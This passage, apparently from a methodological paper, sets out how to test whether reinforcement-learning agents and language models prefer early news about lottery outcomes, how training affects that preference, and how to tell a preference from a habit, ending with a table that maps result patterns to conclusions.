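With a 5 per cent cut to the basic lottery, R_E is 9.5 and R_L is 10. An agent that chooses early news 90 per cent of the time gets a push of 0.09 × (−0.5) = −0.045, whatever its reason for choosing early news. If early news doesn't reduce the payout, the push is zero and the choice can persist indefinitely, so its persistence doesn't reveal the reason either.

In that experiment, the control agent with a bonus for informed steps keeps choosing early news only because the bonus remains part of its reward. If the tester trains this agent on lottery points alone, the early option is worth 9.5 points, and training removes a preference the agent certainly had. Continued training can therefore show whether the agent is currently rewarded for information, but not where its preference came from.

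Studies of language models support the same caution. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, one of them near zero, and its choices matched the targets closely. This shows that training can change a model's attitude to risk, but not that the model originally avoided risk as a means to something else.

You et al. found that training can reduce a penalised behaviour without teaching the model to weigh the penalty. Their main method cut the points that Qwen3-4B lost through bad decisions by 80 per cent. Training in which the stated terms did not match the example still cut the loss by 56 per cent. But when the experimenters deducted points for answering alone instead of for asking, the model trained this way lost more points than before. It had probably learned to ask less, whatever the terms.

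After any such training, the tester should repeat the whole price ladder with new wording. A model whose premium has fallen from 8 to 4 per cent will refuse early news at a cost of 5 per cent but still choose it at 3 per cent.

### Is a generalised habit a preference?

An agent that learned to look early because it helped, and still does so when it doesn't help, has a habit that has spread beyond its original use. This is arguably still a preference, because we defined a preference at the start as a stable pattern of choice, whatever its history. If the agent gives up 4 per cent of its reward for early news but not 8 per cent, ranks the options consistently and does the same in unfamiliar settings, then the premium predicts its behaviour as well as it would for any other agent. Researchers describe the starlings that gave up most of their food for a signal as preferring the informative option,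 even though the birds may also have been following a rule that once served them well.

The case against is that a preference should be for something. A habit can be tied to a label, a tool or a position, and can continue after it stops delivering what it used to. The agents studied by Zhang and colleagues kept searching after judging the results useless. It would be odd to say they preferred information, since by their own account they weren't getting any. An agent that wrongly expects to be able to use the news is a different case, because it has misunderstood the trial and need not care about early news for its own sake.

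To separate some of these cases, the tester can also keep the early option's label and description but add a sentence saying that the signal is broken in this round and will be random. An agent that wants the news should stop paying for the option at once, without further training, so one that continues has a habit of choosing it. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the tester needs to replace the sentence with an on-screen marker whose meaning the agent has learned in other trials.

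It seems reasonable to call a generalised habit a preference if it passes this test, changes with how much reward the agent must give up to learn early, and holds across wordings. How the habit arose is a separate question, but the answer helps predict which other agents will have it. A habit that formed because learning early was useful in training may not appear in agents trained differently, while one that formed because the reward itself favoured learning early should reappear in agents trained with that reward.

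### What each pattern of results supports

Each row assumes that the trial passed the checks on its design, and that the tester balanced the order and labels.

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Takes early news when it is free and refuses it at a 1 per cent cost | Any premium is below 1 per cent. The free choices may only break a tie. |
| The 90 per cent interval for the premium lies inside the margin, and the agent chooses early news when it is useful | The agent is indifferent to within the margin. It may still care about gradual news or about losses. |
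| Chooses each option equally often, even when early news is useful | The test says nothing about timing. The agent missed or ignored the signal. |
| Takes the early option at every price, including a 90 per cent cut | The agent ignores prices or has not understood them. It has no measurable premium. |
| Gives up reward for early news about its own lottery but not about another draw, in every wording | The agent has a timing preference of the measured size, whatever its origin. |
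| Gives up as much for early news about an irrelevant draw | The agent has a general taste for information or a habit of seeking it. |
| Gives up reward to get late news | The agent has a negative premium, if late news has no hidden use and seeing a result early does not harm its performance. |
| The premium changes sign with the wording | The choices depend on the description. Any conclusion applies to one wording at a time. |
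| Keeps paying for the option after learning that its signal is broken | The agent has a habit tied to the option, and no demonstrated preference for the news. |
| Only agents that could once use early news give up reward for it | Past usefulness produced the taste. It is intrinsic in the first sense and not in the third. |
| Agents with and without that history give up the same share | The cause is something they share, such as a bonus, a memory fault or the learning rule. |
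| The premium disappears after training that penalises early news | Training can remove the preference. Its origin remains unknown. |
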